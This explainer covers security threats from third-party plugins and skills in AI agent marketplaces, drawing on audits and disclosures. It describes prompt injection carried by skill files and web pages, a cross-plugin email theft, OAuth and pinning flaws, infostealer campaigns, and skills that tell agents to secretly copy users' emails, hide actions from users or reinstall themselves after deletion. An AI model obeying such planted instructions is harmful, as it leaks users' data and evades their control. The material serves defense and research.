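# Malicious and vulnerable third-party plugins and skills in AI agent marketplaces

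## What are agent plugins and skills, and what can one do once installed?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, read files or send messages. Users can extend an agent with plugins and skills, many written by strangers. A *plugin* is an installable extension that connects the agent to a service or gives it new functions. A *skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. A *marketplace* or *registry* is the site or index where users, and sometimes agents themselves, find these extensions. Some extensions have security flaws, and some are designed to steal data or take control of the agent.

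Claude Code and OpenClaw come up often in this subject. Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs code on the user's computer. OpenClaw is an agent developed openly on the code-hosting site GitHub. *After the Party* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's skill registry, reports that the agent went viral in the first half of 2026. People connect it to their Slack workspaces, financial accounts and social media, according to *ClawdPwned*, a security audit of OpenClaw skills. What an extension can access depends mostly on what its agent can access, and these two agents can access a great deal.

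### One skill from publication to use

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a skill for PDF documents. Anthropic's model, Claude, already understood PDFs well but had limited ability to edit them, for instance to fill in a form, and the skill supplies the procedure for doing so. Anthropic built this skill for its own product, but a stranger could offer one built the same way through a marketplace.

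A skill's author writes a text file called SKILL.md, with a name and description followed by instructions. The PDF skill also has two other text files, including one about forms, and a short Python script that lists the fields in a form. The author uploads the skill's folder to a marketplace or leaves it in a public code repository that the marketplace links to. Users search the catalogue and pick a listing. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, also shows them the version history, download counts, stars and a summary of security scans, according to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026). Installing the skill puts its folder into the agent's environment.

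When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill into its system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any conversation. If the user then asks it to fill in a tax form, the model matches the request to the PDF skill's description and reads the whole of SKILL.md. That file mentions the separate instructions for forms, so the model opens those too. It may then run the Python script to extract the fields, and it completes the form with the result. Anthropic calls this staged loading "progressive disclosure". It lets a skill hold far more text than the model can take in at once, because most of the skill stays on disk until a task needs it.

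Because skills load in stages, Claude can run a skill's script without first reading it. This saves room in the model's context, and the code behaves the same way each time. However, it also means that a stranger's code can run on a machine where neither the user nor the model has looked at it. The skill's description deserves suspicion too, because the skill's author wrote it and the model relies on it when choosing a skill. Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources, or otherwise to read the bundled files first and check for anything that connects to outside servers.

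Many skills contain no script. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) gathered 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. It found at least one script in 44.1% of the skills on ClawHub, but in only 11.8% to 15.7% of those from the other sources.

### From remote service to local folder

OpenAI introduced the first widely used plugins for a language model in March 2023, when it added them to ChatGPT. Travel sites, shops and Slack were among the first partners. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, a developer had to supply a web interface that the model could call, along with a manifest, a short file containing the plugin's name, its descriptions and a link to the technical details.

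*LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) traced what happened after a user enabled the travel site Kayak's plugin in ChatGPT. ChatGPT first added the plugin's description and list of functions to the model's context. If the user then asked about flights, the model selected the plugin and chose which details to send, such as the city of departure. Kayak's server ran the search and returned the results, which the model rewrote for the user. The request could also include the user's country and state, which the user had not typed. Each plugin's manifest had one description for users and another for the model. Kayak used the same wording in both, but the two fields could differ, so a user who had read one had not necessarily read what the model was given.

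The developer's code did not run on the user's computer. The developer received whatever data the model included in its requests, and could also gain access to accounts the user had linked. The text sent back was added to the conversation for the model to read. The security firm Salt Labs published flaws in this system in 2024, when OpenAI was already closing it down. A notice on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, set 19 March 2024 as the end of new installations and 9 April as the end of existing conversations.

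Installing a skill puts a stranger's files on the user's computer. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the skill typically gets the user's full privileges on the machine, with little scrutiny or confirmation. According to OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), that gives it access to the keys that programs use to identify themselves to online services, login credentials for remote machines, cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and the command line. An agent that runs inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, would expose less. Users can open a skill's folder and read it, whereas ChatGPT users in 2023 could not inspect the code on Kayak's server, but this helps only those who read the files.

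The word "plugin" has come to mean a package. On 6 August 2026, GitHub, Amazon Web Services, Anysphere (which makes the code editor Cursor), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel published a common format, and Google joined as a maintainer the same day, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). A plugin in this format is a directory with a small manifest, and it can hold skills and the settings for MCP servers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets agents call outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers those tools, running either on the user's machine or remotely. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as able to load these packages at launch.

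The format specifies where a plugin's files go and deliberately little else. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Hou, Wang and Blount (2026) write for Google that version 1 has no install mechanism, no permission model, no sandboxing requirement and no check on where a package came from. They defend these omissions on the grounds that a code editor and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users. That is a reasonable argument about standards, but every client must still build its own protections, and the same package, good or bad, can now be used in all of them.

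The Agent Plugins specification requires a client to refuse any package path that leads outside the plugin's own folder. The same passage states that this rule does not sandbox the processes a plugin starts, so a server program from the package could still open files elsewhere on the computer.

Some of the new packages still connect the agent to a remote service, as plugins did in 2023. ClawHub carries plugins as well as skills, and a typical listing is *RADAAR*, which manages social media accounts. Once the user installs it and enters a key for the service, the agent gains 94 tools, including ones for scheduling posts and sending messages. All of them pass their requests to RADAAR's server. Nothing about this is malicious, but it shows how much authority a user hands over in an ordinary installation.

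### Why written instructions can do harm

An instruction in SKILL.md has no effect until an agent reads it, but it can then cause the agent to do anything its tools allow. For example, a skill for tidying notes could include a sentence directing the agent to collect the user's saved passwords and include them in a report to an outside address. The skill's folder needs no code, because the agent can write and run the necessary commands itself. A well-trained model may refuse, and many would refuse something so crude. But OWASP cites a finding by the security company Snyk that three lines in a SKILL.md file were enough to send out a user's SSH keys, which give access to remote computers.

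*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* distinguishes a code channel, the bundled scripts, from an instruction channel, the text that the agent reads and follows. The text is harder to inspect, because a program can search a script for operations that theft usually requires, but the same request can be phrased in English in many ways. Liu and colleagues found that matching fixed patterns was not sufficient for skill instructions, and added a language model to read them.

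In a *prompt injection* attack, text that an agent reads as data makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Typically, a user asks the agent to summarize a web page or e-mail, and a line in the document tells the agent to do something else. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the document as text and can't reliably tell whose instructions to follow. When OpenAI launched plugins in 2023, it reported that its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent e-mails.

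Attacking an agent through a malicious skill is easier than through a malicious web page. An agent loads SKILL.md in order to follow its instructions, whereas a web page attack works only if the agent mistakes data for a command. Researchers, including Liu and colleagues, also use "prompt injection" for hostile instructions in skills. This looser usage does little harm if readers remember the difference, which matters for defense. Training an agent to ignore instructions in outside documents would not obviously protect it from a skill that its user has chosen to install.

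### Vulnerable and malicious extensions

An extension is *vulnerable* if its author means no harm but it has flaws that an attacker can use. It is *malicious* if someone wrote or altered it to harm those who install it, as in the ClawHavoc campaign of January 2026, which spread password-stealing software through ClawHub. The user may lose the same data either way. An honest author can fix the flaws in a vulnerable extension, but a malicious one has to be removed from the registry.

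Malicious and vulnerable skills are easier to define than to tell apart. Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious only if its implementation points to intentional abuse rather than an incidental bug. They give the example of code that reads environment variables, the settings a computer passes to its programs, which often include secret keys. The same line of code may be normal configuration or the first step of a theft. Iqbal and colleagues had similarly cautioned that the risks they identified in ChatGPT plugins could have come from bugs, poor practice or badly defined interfaces. A reported share of "unsafe" skills is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind it covers. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), which screened the entire ClawHub registry, used separate categories for vulnerabilities and for attacks specific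 to agents.

Security specialists treat both as supply-chain problems, meaning risks that enter a system through components made by others. OWASP, a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, gave these risks their own entry, ASI04 (Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities), in the list for agents it released on 9 December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which introduces the list, links the entry to how easily attackers can poison components that agents pick up while running.

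### Hosted and indexed registries

Marketplaces either host skills themselves or list skills stored elsewhere. ClawHub hosts the files and reviews what authors upload. Skills.sh is an index of skills stored in other people's repositories, mostly on GitHub. SkillsDirectory also points to outside repositories, but it moderates submissions and scans them against a set of rules.

Who controls a skill's files after it is listed depends on whether the marketplace hosts them or only links to them. ClawHub can take a bad file down. The operator of an index can delete a listing, but the repository's owner can change or remove the contents at any time. When Holzbauer and colleagues tried to download the skills that indexes listed, 21,800 were no longer in the linked repositories, and another 188 repositories had become private or required a login. Outsiders could also have taken over seven abandoned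 repositories, which 121 listed skills pointed to. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. Anyone who installed it after a takeover would have received whatever the new owner had put there, under a listing that looked the same as before.

Counts of the main registries from early 2026 give an idea of the scale.

| Registry | Distribution | Skills listed | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
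| ClawHub | Hosts the files | 18,412 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| Skills.sh | Indexes repositories | 86,800 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| SkillsDirectory | Indexes repositories, with moderation | 36,109 | 9 March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| skillsmp | Indexes repositories | 73,193 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |
| skills.rest | Indexes repositories | 25,187 | January 2026 | Liu and colleagues |

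These numbers went out of date within months. *After the Party*, published in September 2026, reports that three security scanners had all covered the same 61,990 ClawHub skills, so the registry held at least that many, more than three times the March figure. The number of observable skills there had nearly doubled in 91 days, although new listings were being created more slowly by the end of the study. On skillsmp, the count rose from 15,082 in December 2025, as cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), to 73,193 a month later. Those two figures come from separate crawls, so some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search.

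Summing the table's rows would overstate the total, because the indexes often point to the same repositories. You also can't tell from the number of listings how many people a bad one would reach. On ClawHub, the most popular tenth of skills accounted for 46.93% of all downloads.

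## How can a plugin that means no harm expose its users?

An honest author's plugin can still expose its users' data to an outsider, because it depends on other people's work. In 2023, ChatGPT plugins depended on OpenAI, and in many cases on another company's toolkit, to handle logins correctly. Today's skills and plugins depend on the right person keeping control of a code repository and on the agent fetching the version that somebody reviewed.

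### Logging in to a ChatGPT plugin

OAuth is the standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without giving it the password. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) explains it with a user called Dan. Suppose Dan wants to install AskTheCode, a ChatGPT plugin that answers questions about the code in a user's GitHub account.

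1. Dan picks the plugin in ChatGPT, which sends his browser to the plugin's site along with a return address.
2. Dan approves the connection there. He also lets AskTheCode into his GitHub account, and AskTheCode stores the credentials for it.
3. The plugin's site creates a secret code that stands for Dan's account, and sends his browser back to the return address with that code.
4. ChatGPT uses the code to connect to Dan's account at AskTheCode, and through it can reach his files on GitHub.

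The code works like a password, so the plugin's site must issue it only to Dan and send it only to ChatGPT. ChatGPT must also check that a code arriving in Dan's browser belongs to an installation he started. Salt Labs, Salt Security's research group, found each of these checks missing in at least one case.

ChatGPT itself did not reliably check that the user completing a plugin installation was the one who had started it. OAuth guards against this with a value called "state", which ChatGPT creates when Dan begins the installation and checks when it comes back with the code. The value should be random so that nobody else can supply it, but ChatGPT's was not, and an attacker could guess it. The attacker could therefore write a plugin, use it to obtain a code for their own account, and send Dan a link containing that code. The link led to OpenAI's real website, and one click installed the attacker's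 plugin in Dan's ChatGPT without asking him to confirm.

In this attack, the new plugin could tell ChatGPT to forward almost everything the victim wrote, including any passwords. Carmel says many developers regard this kind of attack as harmless because it connects the victim to the attacker's account without giving the attacker access to the victim's. Although the plugin is malicious, the attack relies on a mistake by OpenAI, which can be fixed by using a state value that outsiders cannot predict.

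PluginLab, whose toolkit other developers used to build ChatGPT plugins, ran a server that issued login codes without checking who was asking. A request only had to include the user's member ID, which PluginLab made from the user's email address with SHA-1, a public formula that always turns the same text into the same string. AskTheCode was one of the plugins affected. An attacker who knew a user's email address could work out the ID, get a code for the user's AskTheCode account and connect that account to the attacker's own ChatGPT. The attacker could then list the user's private repositories and read the files, all without the user clicking on anything.

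Carmel demonstrated the attack by reading a private file from a victim's repository. The flaw was in PluginLab, the toolkit used to build AskTheCode, and dozens of other plugins built with it were also affected. The data an attacker could reach through each plugin depended on which accounts its users had connected. The fix is to issue a user's code only to someone who has logged in as that user. Random member IDs would have made the attack harder, but IDs are not secret, so the server should not have accepted one as proof of identity.

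The third flaw was in Charts by Kesem AI, a plugin whose login page did not check the return address. An attacker could send Dan a link to the real login page with a different return address. If Dan clicked it, Kesem AI would send his code to the attacker, who could then take over his plugin account.

Salt Labs found the same flaw in several other plugins. Some developers had checked that the return address was on OpenAI's domain, but not which page it led to. An attacker's own plugin would have a return page on the same domain, so each plugin's site has to compare the whole address with the one it expects. The plugin developers were at fault, though Carmel thinks OpenAI could have helped. OpenAI's documentation explained the login process without much attention to security, and Salt Labs asked the company to add a warning about return addresses.

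### Disclosure, and what became of GPTs

Salt Labs found the flaw in ChatGPT on 25 June 2023 and gave OpenAI the details on 10 July. It found and reported the PluginLab and Kesem AI flaws that September. All three companies had fixed the flaws by 27 February 2024, and Salt published its findings on 13 March, six days before OpenAI stopped users from installing new plugins. By then the findings were more useful to developers of later plugin systems than to people still using plugins.

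Salt Security (2024) said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in the wild. PluginLab told Salt that an internal investigation had found no compromised user data. Neither company explained how it had checked. These statements offer limited reassurance, because an intruder with a valid code could have been hard to distinguish from the real user in a plugin's records.

In November 2023, OpenAI introduced GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT that any developer can publish and that connect to outside services through a feature called Actions. Carmel credits OpenAI with solving most of the plugin problems in GPTs, partly by warning users whenever ChatGPT sends data to a third party. However, a press release that Carmel's company issued the same day describes the risks of GPTs as similar to those of plugins.

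Carmel also wrote that GPTs did not fully solve the problem, and promised a second article about a vulnerability in several third-party GPTs. In June 2026 the original article still had no link to a follow-up. Without the details, it's impossible to judge how serious the remaining flaw was, or whether OpenAI or the developers were at fault.

### A web page that could fetch email

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack that correct logins would not have stopped. It used two ordinary ChatGPT plugins. WebPilot fetched web pages, and Zapier could act on accounts that the user had linked to it, including Gmail. ChatGPT opened a web page through WebPilot and followed a prompt injection on the page. It had Zapier retrieve the latest email, summarized the email, and then used WebPilot again to open a web address containing the summary. That request sent the summary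 to whoever ran the server at that address.

Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called a demonstration of email theft the first working proof he had seen that prompt injection could steal private data through ChatGPT plugins. Email theft is especially harmful because, as Thacker (2023) points out, someone who can read a person's email can often take over most of their other accounts.

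The attack worked because text from one plugin could direct the use of another. Neither plugin had malfunctioned. WebPilot fetched a page, and Zapier fetched an email, which the user had given it permission to do. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, uses the term "confused deputy" for this, meaning a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on their behalf. Rehberger named the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after an older web attack in which a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in.

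Cross-site request forgery mostly threatens actions, such as changing a password, because the hostile page usually cannot see the other site's reply. In ChatGPT, the plugin's reply enters the same conversation as the attacker's instructions, which can direct the model to send that reply elsewhere. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that a plugin that only reads data is therefore also at risk.

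Zapier responded by requiring users to confirm actions while logged in. Without the login, an attacker who can instruct ChatGPT could also tell it to open a confirmation link in the chat. The change protected Zapier's users, but every other developer had to add something similar. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to build a general protection into ChatGPT.

Of the 445 approved plugins Rehberger reviewed, 51 used OAuth, which suggests that they acted for the user or could see personal data. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that a sample of these included more plugins open to the same attack. One was Chat with Code, which worked with users' GitHub accounts. In Rehberger's demonstration, a malicious web page used it to create repositories in a user's account. OpenAI removed Chat with Code from the store, but this did not change the other plugins.

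The same kind of attack still worked after OpenAI discontinued plugins. ChatGPT now links to email and storage through connectors, which came out of beta in December 2025. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes emails containing text that the recipient does not notice but that ChatGPT reads and treats as instructions. OpenAI patched the flaws on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Rehberger had demonstrated the same underlying problem two and a half years earlier.

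### Abandoned repositories and forgotten keys

The skill indexes brought a different weakness, in which a skill's author could expose users just by changing a GitHub username. A repository's address includes its owner's account name. If the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, but the old name may become available. A stranger who registers it could create a new repository at the old address and take over the skill's listing. GitHub retires the names of repositories with enough downloads, so the less popular ones are at risk.

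Holzbauer and colleagues tested for this by registering accounts under the vacant names and entering the repository names without creating the repositories. This showed whether GitHub would have allowed a takeover, and it left the redirects intact. They found the seven vulnerable repositories described earlier, behind 77 skills on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory, or roughly one listing in a thousand on each site. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032.

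Those numbers are small, but they are a minimum because the researchers checked only repositories with at least five stars. They set that limit because registering GitHub accounts can't be automated. They have kept the account names they registered so that nobody else can use them. That protects these 121 skills, but more will become vulnerable as other authors rename their accounts. The researchers told both sites about the problem and recommended that they distribute the files themselves, as ClawHub does.

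AIR, a company that sells security products for agent plugins and skills, gives a much larger figure. Its *Plugin4Shell* cites earlier research in which 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. The summary does not make clear whether criminals or AIR's own researchers hijacked the skills, so the figure is better evidence that the method works than of how often attackers use it.

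Authors can also expose their own information. Holzbauer and colleagues report finding 12 working passwords and keys in the skills they collected, although their breakdown by service adds up to 14. Most were keys for AI services such as NVIDIA, ElevenLabs and Gemini, which a stranger could use at the owner's expense. Three were database logins, and the harm from those would depend on what the databases held. The researchers suggest they found so few because authors who publish on GitHub know that anyone can read their files. They also found that ClawHub's API returned the email addresses linked to authors' GitHub accounts, which its website did not show.

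### Pinned plugins that could still change

The usual defense against a repository that changes after review is *pinning*, which fixes an installation to the exact version of the code that was reviewed. Without it, a user who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment (Red Hat, 2026). Git, the version-control system behind GitHub, gives each saved version a 40-character identifier, so a marketplace can review one version and put its identifier in the catalogue. If someone later takes over the repository and adds new code, agents should keep installing the old version. But users also won't get an honest author's fixes until the marketplace updates the pin.

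On 17 September 2026, AIR reported a flaw, which it named Plugin4Shell, in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI pinned plugins. These coding agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. An attacker who controlled the plugin's repository could exploit an ambiguity in how Git looks up names to make the agent fetch different code and still record the installation as correctly pinned. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent compares the fetched code with the pin and stops if they do not match.

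A harmless plugin can become malicious after it is installed if an attacker controls its repository. This could happen if the plugin's author turns malicious, someone steals the author's account, or the repository changes hands. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the attacker could replace the plugin on a user's computer without the user doing anything.

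AIR notified all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Fixed version | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June; the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the fix in its public changelog; AIR verified it on 12 August |
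| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no changelog entry for a fix |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product and would not patch it |

OpenAI's changelog entry, a source outside AIR, confirms that the check was missing. For Claude Code, the version number comes from AIR's account of what Anthropic told it. GitHub's documentation still described a pinned Copilot plugin as unaffected by later changes in its repository.

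None of the four vendors had published a security advisory by 18 September, according to a report in The Hacker News that Digital Matters cites. The flaw also had no CVE number, the standard label companies use to track known vulnerabilities. A company that decides when to update by reading advisories or release notes would have had no reason to update Claude Code quickly.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem and says it left millions of agents vulnerable. The first claim is hard to accept because Holzbauer and colleagues had already presented their repository takeovers in May. The second needs qualifying because, as AIR itself notes, GitHub does not allow the kind of name that the main version of the attack depends on. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot therefore required a plugin hosted elsewhere. If plugins are distributed like skills,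 most of which are on GitHub, a large share of them were not exposed to this attack.

A marketplace could reduce the risk by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but AIR objects that this would exclude other hosts the agents officially support. The restriction also would not help users of Gemini CLI, which has its own version of the flaw. The agent applies the pin on the user's computer, so a complete fix has to come from the agent's developer. Gemini CLI will not get one, and Google has been moving its consumer users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, since June.

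## How do malicious skills work, and how common are they?

Most malicious skills that researchers have described rely on instructions that a user or an agent follows, not on a flaw in the agent. In ClawHavoc, the best-known campaign, the instructions were to install a program that the skill supposedly needed.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Its researcher Oren Yomtov ran the audit with the help of an OpenClaw agent and validated every finding. Koi (2026) found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

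A typical ClawHavoc skill was advertised as a tool for summarizing YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Its documentation looked professional but listed another program as required under the heading "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive and run the file inside. The password kept antivirus software from scanning the contents. Mac users had to copy a script from a text-sharing site and paste it into the Terminal app, which runs typed commands. The script displayed an official-looking web address while it downloaded a program from the attackers' server.

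On both systems, the program was an *infostealer*, malware that collects passwords, keys, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Mac version matched Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals can rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The attackers didn't have to write the Mac malware themselves, only get people to install it, and they used ClawHub to do that.

Someone inspecting the skill's folder would have found no malware, only a request to install something else, which many legitimate skills also make. Koi describes users carrying out the steps by hand, while Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same kind of text as instructions for the agent to carry out.

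Cryptocurrency tools were the most common lure, with 111 skills. Koi also counted 57 YouTube utilities, 51 finance and social media tools, and 34 skills for traders on the prediction market Polymarket. Another 29 had names close to ClawHub's own, to catch people who mistyped it, and 28 claimed to keep software up to date. (These categories and a few smaller ones add up to 345, so the counts are slightly off.) Many listings had the same name followed by a few random characters.

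The six skills outside the campaign worked in different ways:

- Two Polymarket skills contained working code with one hostile line buried in it. When the user searched for a market, that line gave the attacker remote control of the computer.
- Three skills for cryptocurrency traders asked users to install a fake login tool. Koi counted them separately, although their Mac version fetched its malware from the same server as ClawHavoc.
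- One weather skill read the agent's own settings file, which can hold secret keys, and sent the contents to an outside address.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on a registry that had grown to more than 10,700. ClawHavoc had spread to about 25 new categories, including fake security scanners.

Attackers continued to use the method after the original campaign. On 17 May, an account published two skills with the same kind of fake prerequisite, this time for users of the charting site TradingView. Unit 42 found that the skills led to a different infostealer on a new server.

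Unit 42 also found two skills that made money without installing malware. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products only through links that paid its publisher, who could change the list of products at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator could buy first at the lowest price, and outsiders might then mistake the agents' activity for real demand. A scan for password theft would flag neither skill, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the first is malicious or just dishonest.

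### Testing skills in a sandbox

Koi's audit covered one registry during an attack. Liu and colleagues looked at a much larger set, the 98,380 skills listed on skills.rest and skillsmp in January 2026, and required stronger evidence before calling a skill malicious.

Researchers first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects keys or downloads and runs a script. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the total.

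The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake keys, and recorded which files it opened and what it sent out. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers independently reviewed them and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the original collection. The registries later removed or delisted all 157.

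Nearly four in five of the skills that behaved suspiciously in the sandbox did not make the final list. Most of those were legitimate tools for sensitive tasks, such as managing passwords or testing a network's defenses.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. Each sandbox run lasted at most 60 seconds, so an attack that waited longer or needed a particular trigger could go unnoticed. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates by hand and classed 1.9% as real attacks that needed more than one session to unfold. If that share holds for the rest, the sandbox missed about 80 malicious skills, and the true rate would be closer to 0.24%.

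Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that take effect only under certain conditions. If most of those skills were malicious, the rate of malicious skills would be about 4%, but a trigger whose condition never occurred during testing is not evidence of bad intent. The sandbox ran Linux, so it could have missed malware built only for Windows or Macs, and the researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched none of their patterns.

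### Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers

Liu and colleagues labeled 632 weaknesses in the 157 skills. Skills that downloaded and ran outside code seldom tried to override the agent's instructions, and vice versa. The team named the first group Data Thieves and the second Agent Hijackers.

The 110 Data Thieves download and run a program from elsewhere, and many also collect keys and send them to the attacker. Attackers mainly use the agent as a convenient way to get onto the computer, much as in ClawHavoc.

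The 16 Agent Hijackers are skills that instruct the agent to act against its user. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message without asking or telling the user. A Slack skill forbade the agent to use the tool it has for asking the user questions. A model that refused such instructions would stop these attacks, but it would not protect a user who personally installs a fake prerequisite.

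Eight skills combined both techniques, and 23 used neither. One of the more unusual skills rerouted everything the user sent to Claude through the attacker's server. Another copied a legitimate PowerPoint skill and added three lines that made the agent run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to a stranger. The other 484 lines were almost identical to the original's, so a quick read would probably have missed the additions.

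A single publisher made 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each one imitated a different brand, but all contained the same 26 lines, including a promise never to transmit the user's credentials. Going by the paper's counts, at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves must have come from this publisher, so the split between the two groups partly reflects one attacker's template.

The same caution applies to the paper's finding that 84.2% of the weaknesses were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in scripts, because this publisher accounts for 58.5% of all the weaknesses. Only a third of the weaknesses involved manipulating the model, so the 84.2% figure also doesn't measure the share of attacks that work that way. Many of the other weaknesses were ordinary commands to download and run a program, written in SKILL.md rather than in a script.

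Later data also suggest that malicious skills often work through their written instructions. *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), by Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, draws on 35,878 skills submitted to the service. VirusTotal classed 6,637 of them as malicious, and 62% of those contained no malicious code. One of these was a tool for looking up World Health Organization statistics, whose author had added an instruction to always report zero malaria in Nigeria.

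That order came after hundreds of blank lines, so a reader might not scroll far enough to see it. VirusTotal found only 90 malicious skills (1.4%) that hid their instructions after blank lines, in comments that web pages do not display, or in invisible characters. In most of the others, anyone who opened the files could have seen the harmful text, although its author might have made it look routine.

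*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at Snyk, reports a very different result for code. All 76 confirmed malicious skills set off the detector for malicious code, and 91% also set off the one for prompt injection. The samples were months apart, which may explain part of the difference. One company may also classify a harmful command in SKILL.md as code, while the other classifies it as an instruction.

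### Skills that turn malicious later

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who published harmless skills in July 2026 and changed them after users had installed them. On 2 July, the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub account with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's skills, which were on Skills.sh by 5 July, still identical to the originals.

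On 11 July, the attacker added a setup guide that directed agents to download and run an infostealer. Skills.sh only links to repositories, so the listings kept the install counts they had gained while the skills were clean. They were on the site's trending list that day.

The attacker also exploited the way agents load skills in stages. The main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful command was in a separate setup guide, which an agent would open only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Several of the skills referred the agent to another skill that used the guide. A user who carefully read one SKILL.md file could have found nothing wrong.

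The same attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks, until Zenity reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. PyPI has had years to attract people who watch for malicious uploads, and Skills.sh evidently had fewer of them in July.

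Some skills can change without a new version being published. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that fetches its instructions from Moltbook's server every time it runs. Whoever controls the server can change the instructions for every agent that has the skill, and a review of the published files would not reveal the change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do not accuse Moltbook of misusing the skill.

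Deleting a malicious skill may not remove it permanently. Zenity (2026) found one that contained instructions for the agent to edit its own system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if someone deleted it.

The most recent large campaign uses fake "improved" versions of popular skills for coding agents. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker has published them since July, and each one includes a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++. The updater loads a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installs an infostealer. On 26 November, AIR counted 487 public repositories that still had the malicious files. Of these, 413 were forks (copies that GitHub users can make with one click), and 20 belonged to real developers whose repositories the attacker had altered with a stolen access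 token.

### Comparing the rates

Published estimates of how many skills are harmful range from 0.16% to 26.1%. The highest comes from a January 2026 study of 31,132 skills that counted any skill with a pattern associated with vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues object that the study could not distinguish malicious intent from developers' mistakes or confirm that the suspicious code ever ran. The 26.1% figure is therefore an estimate of how many skills deserve a closer look, and weak evidence of how many are malicious.

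| Source | Registry | Date (2026) | Skills examined | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub | Early February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Koi | ClawHub | 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub | 3 February | 3,984 | Malicious skills confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Mainly ClawHub | 3 February | 3,984 | Skills with a critical security issue | 534 (13.4%) |
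| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp | January | 98,380 | Malicious skills confirmed by sandbox and review | 157 (0.16%) |
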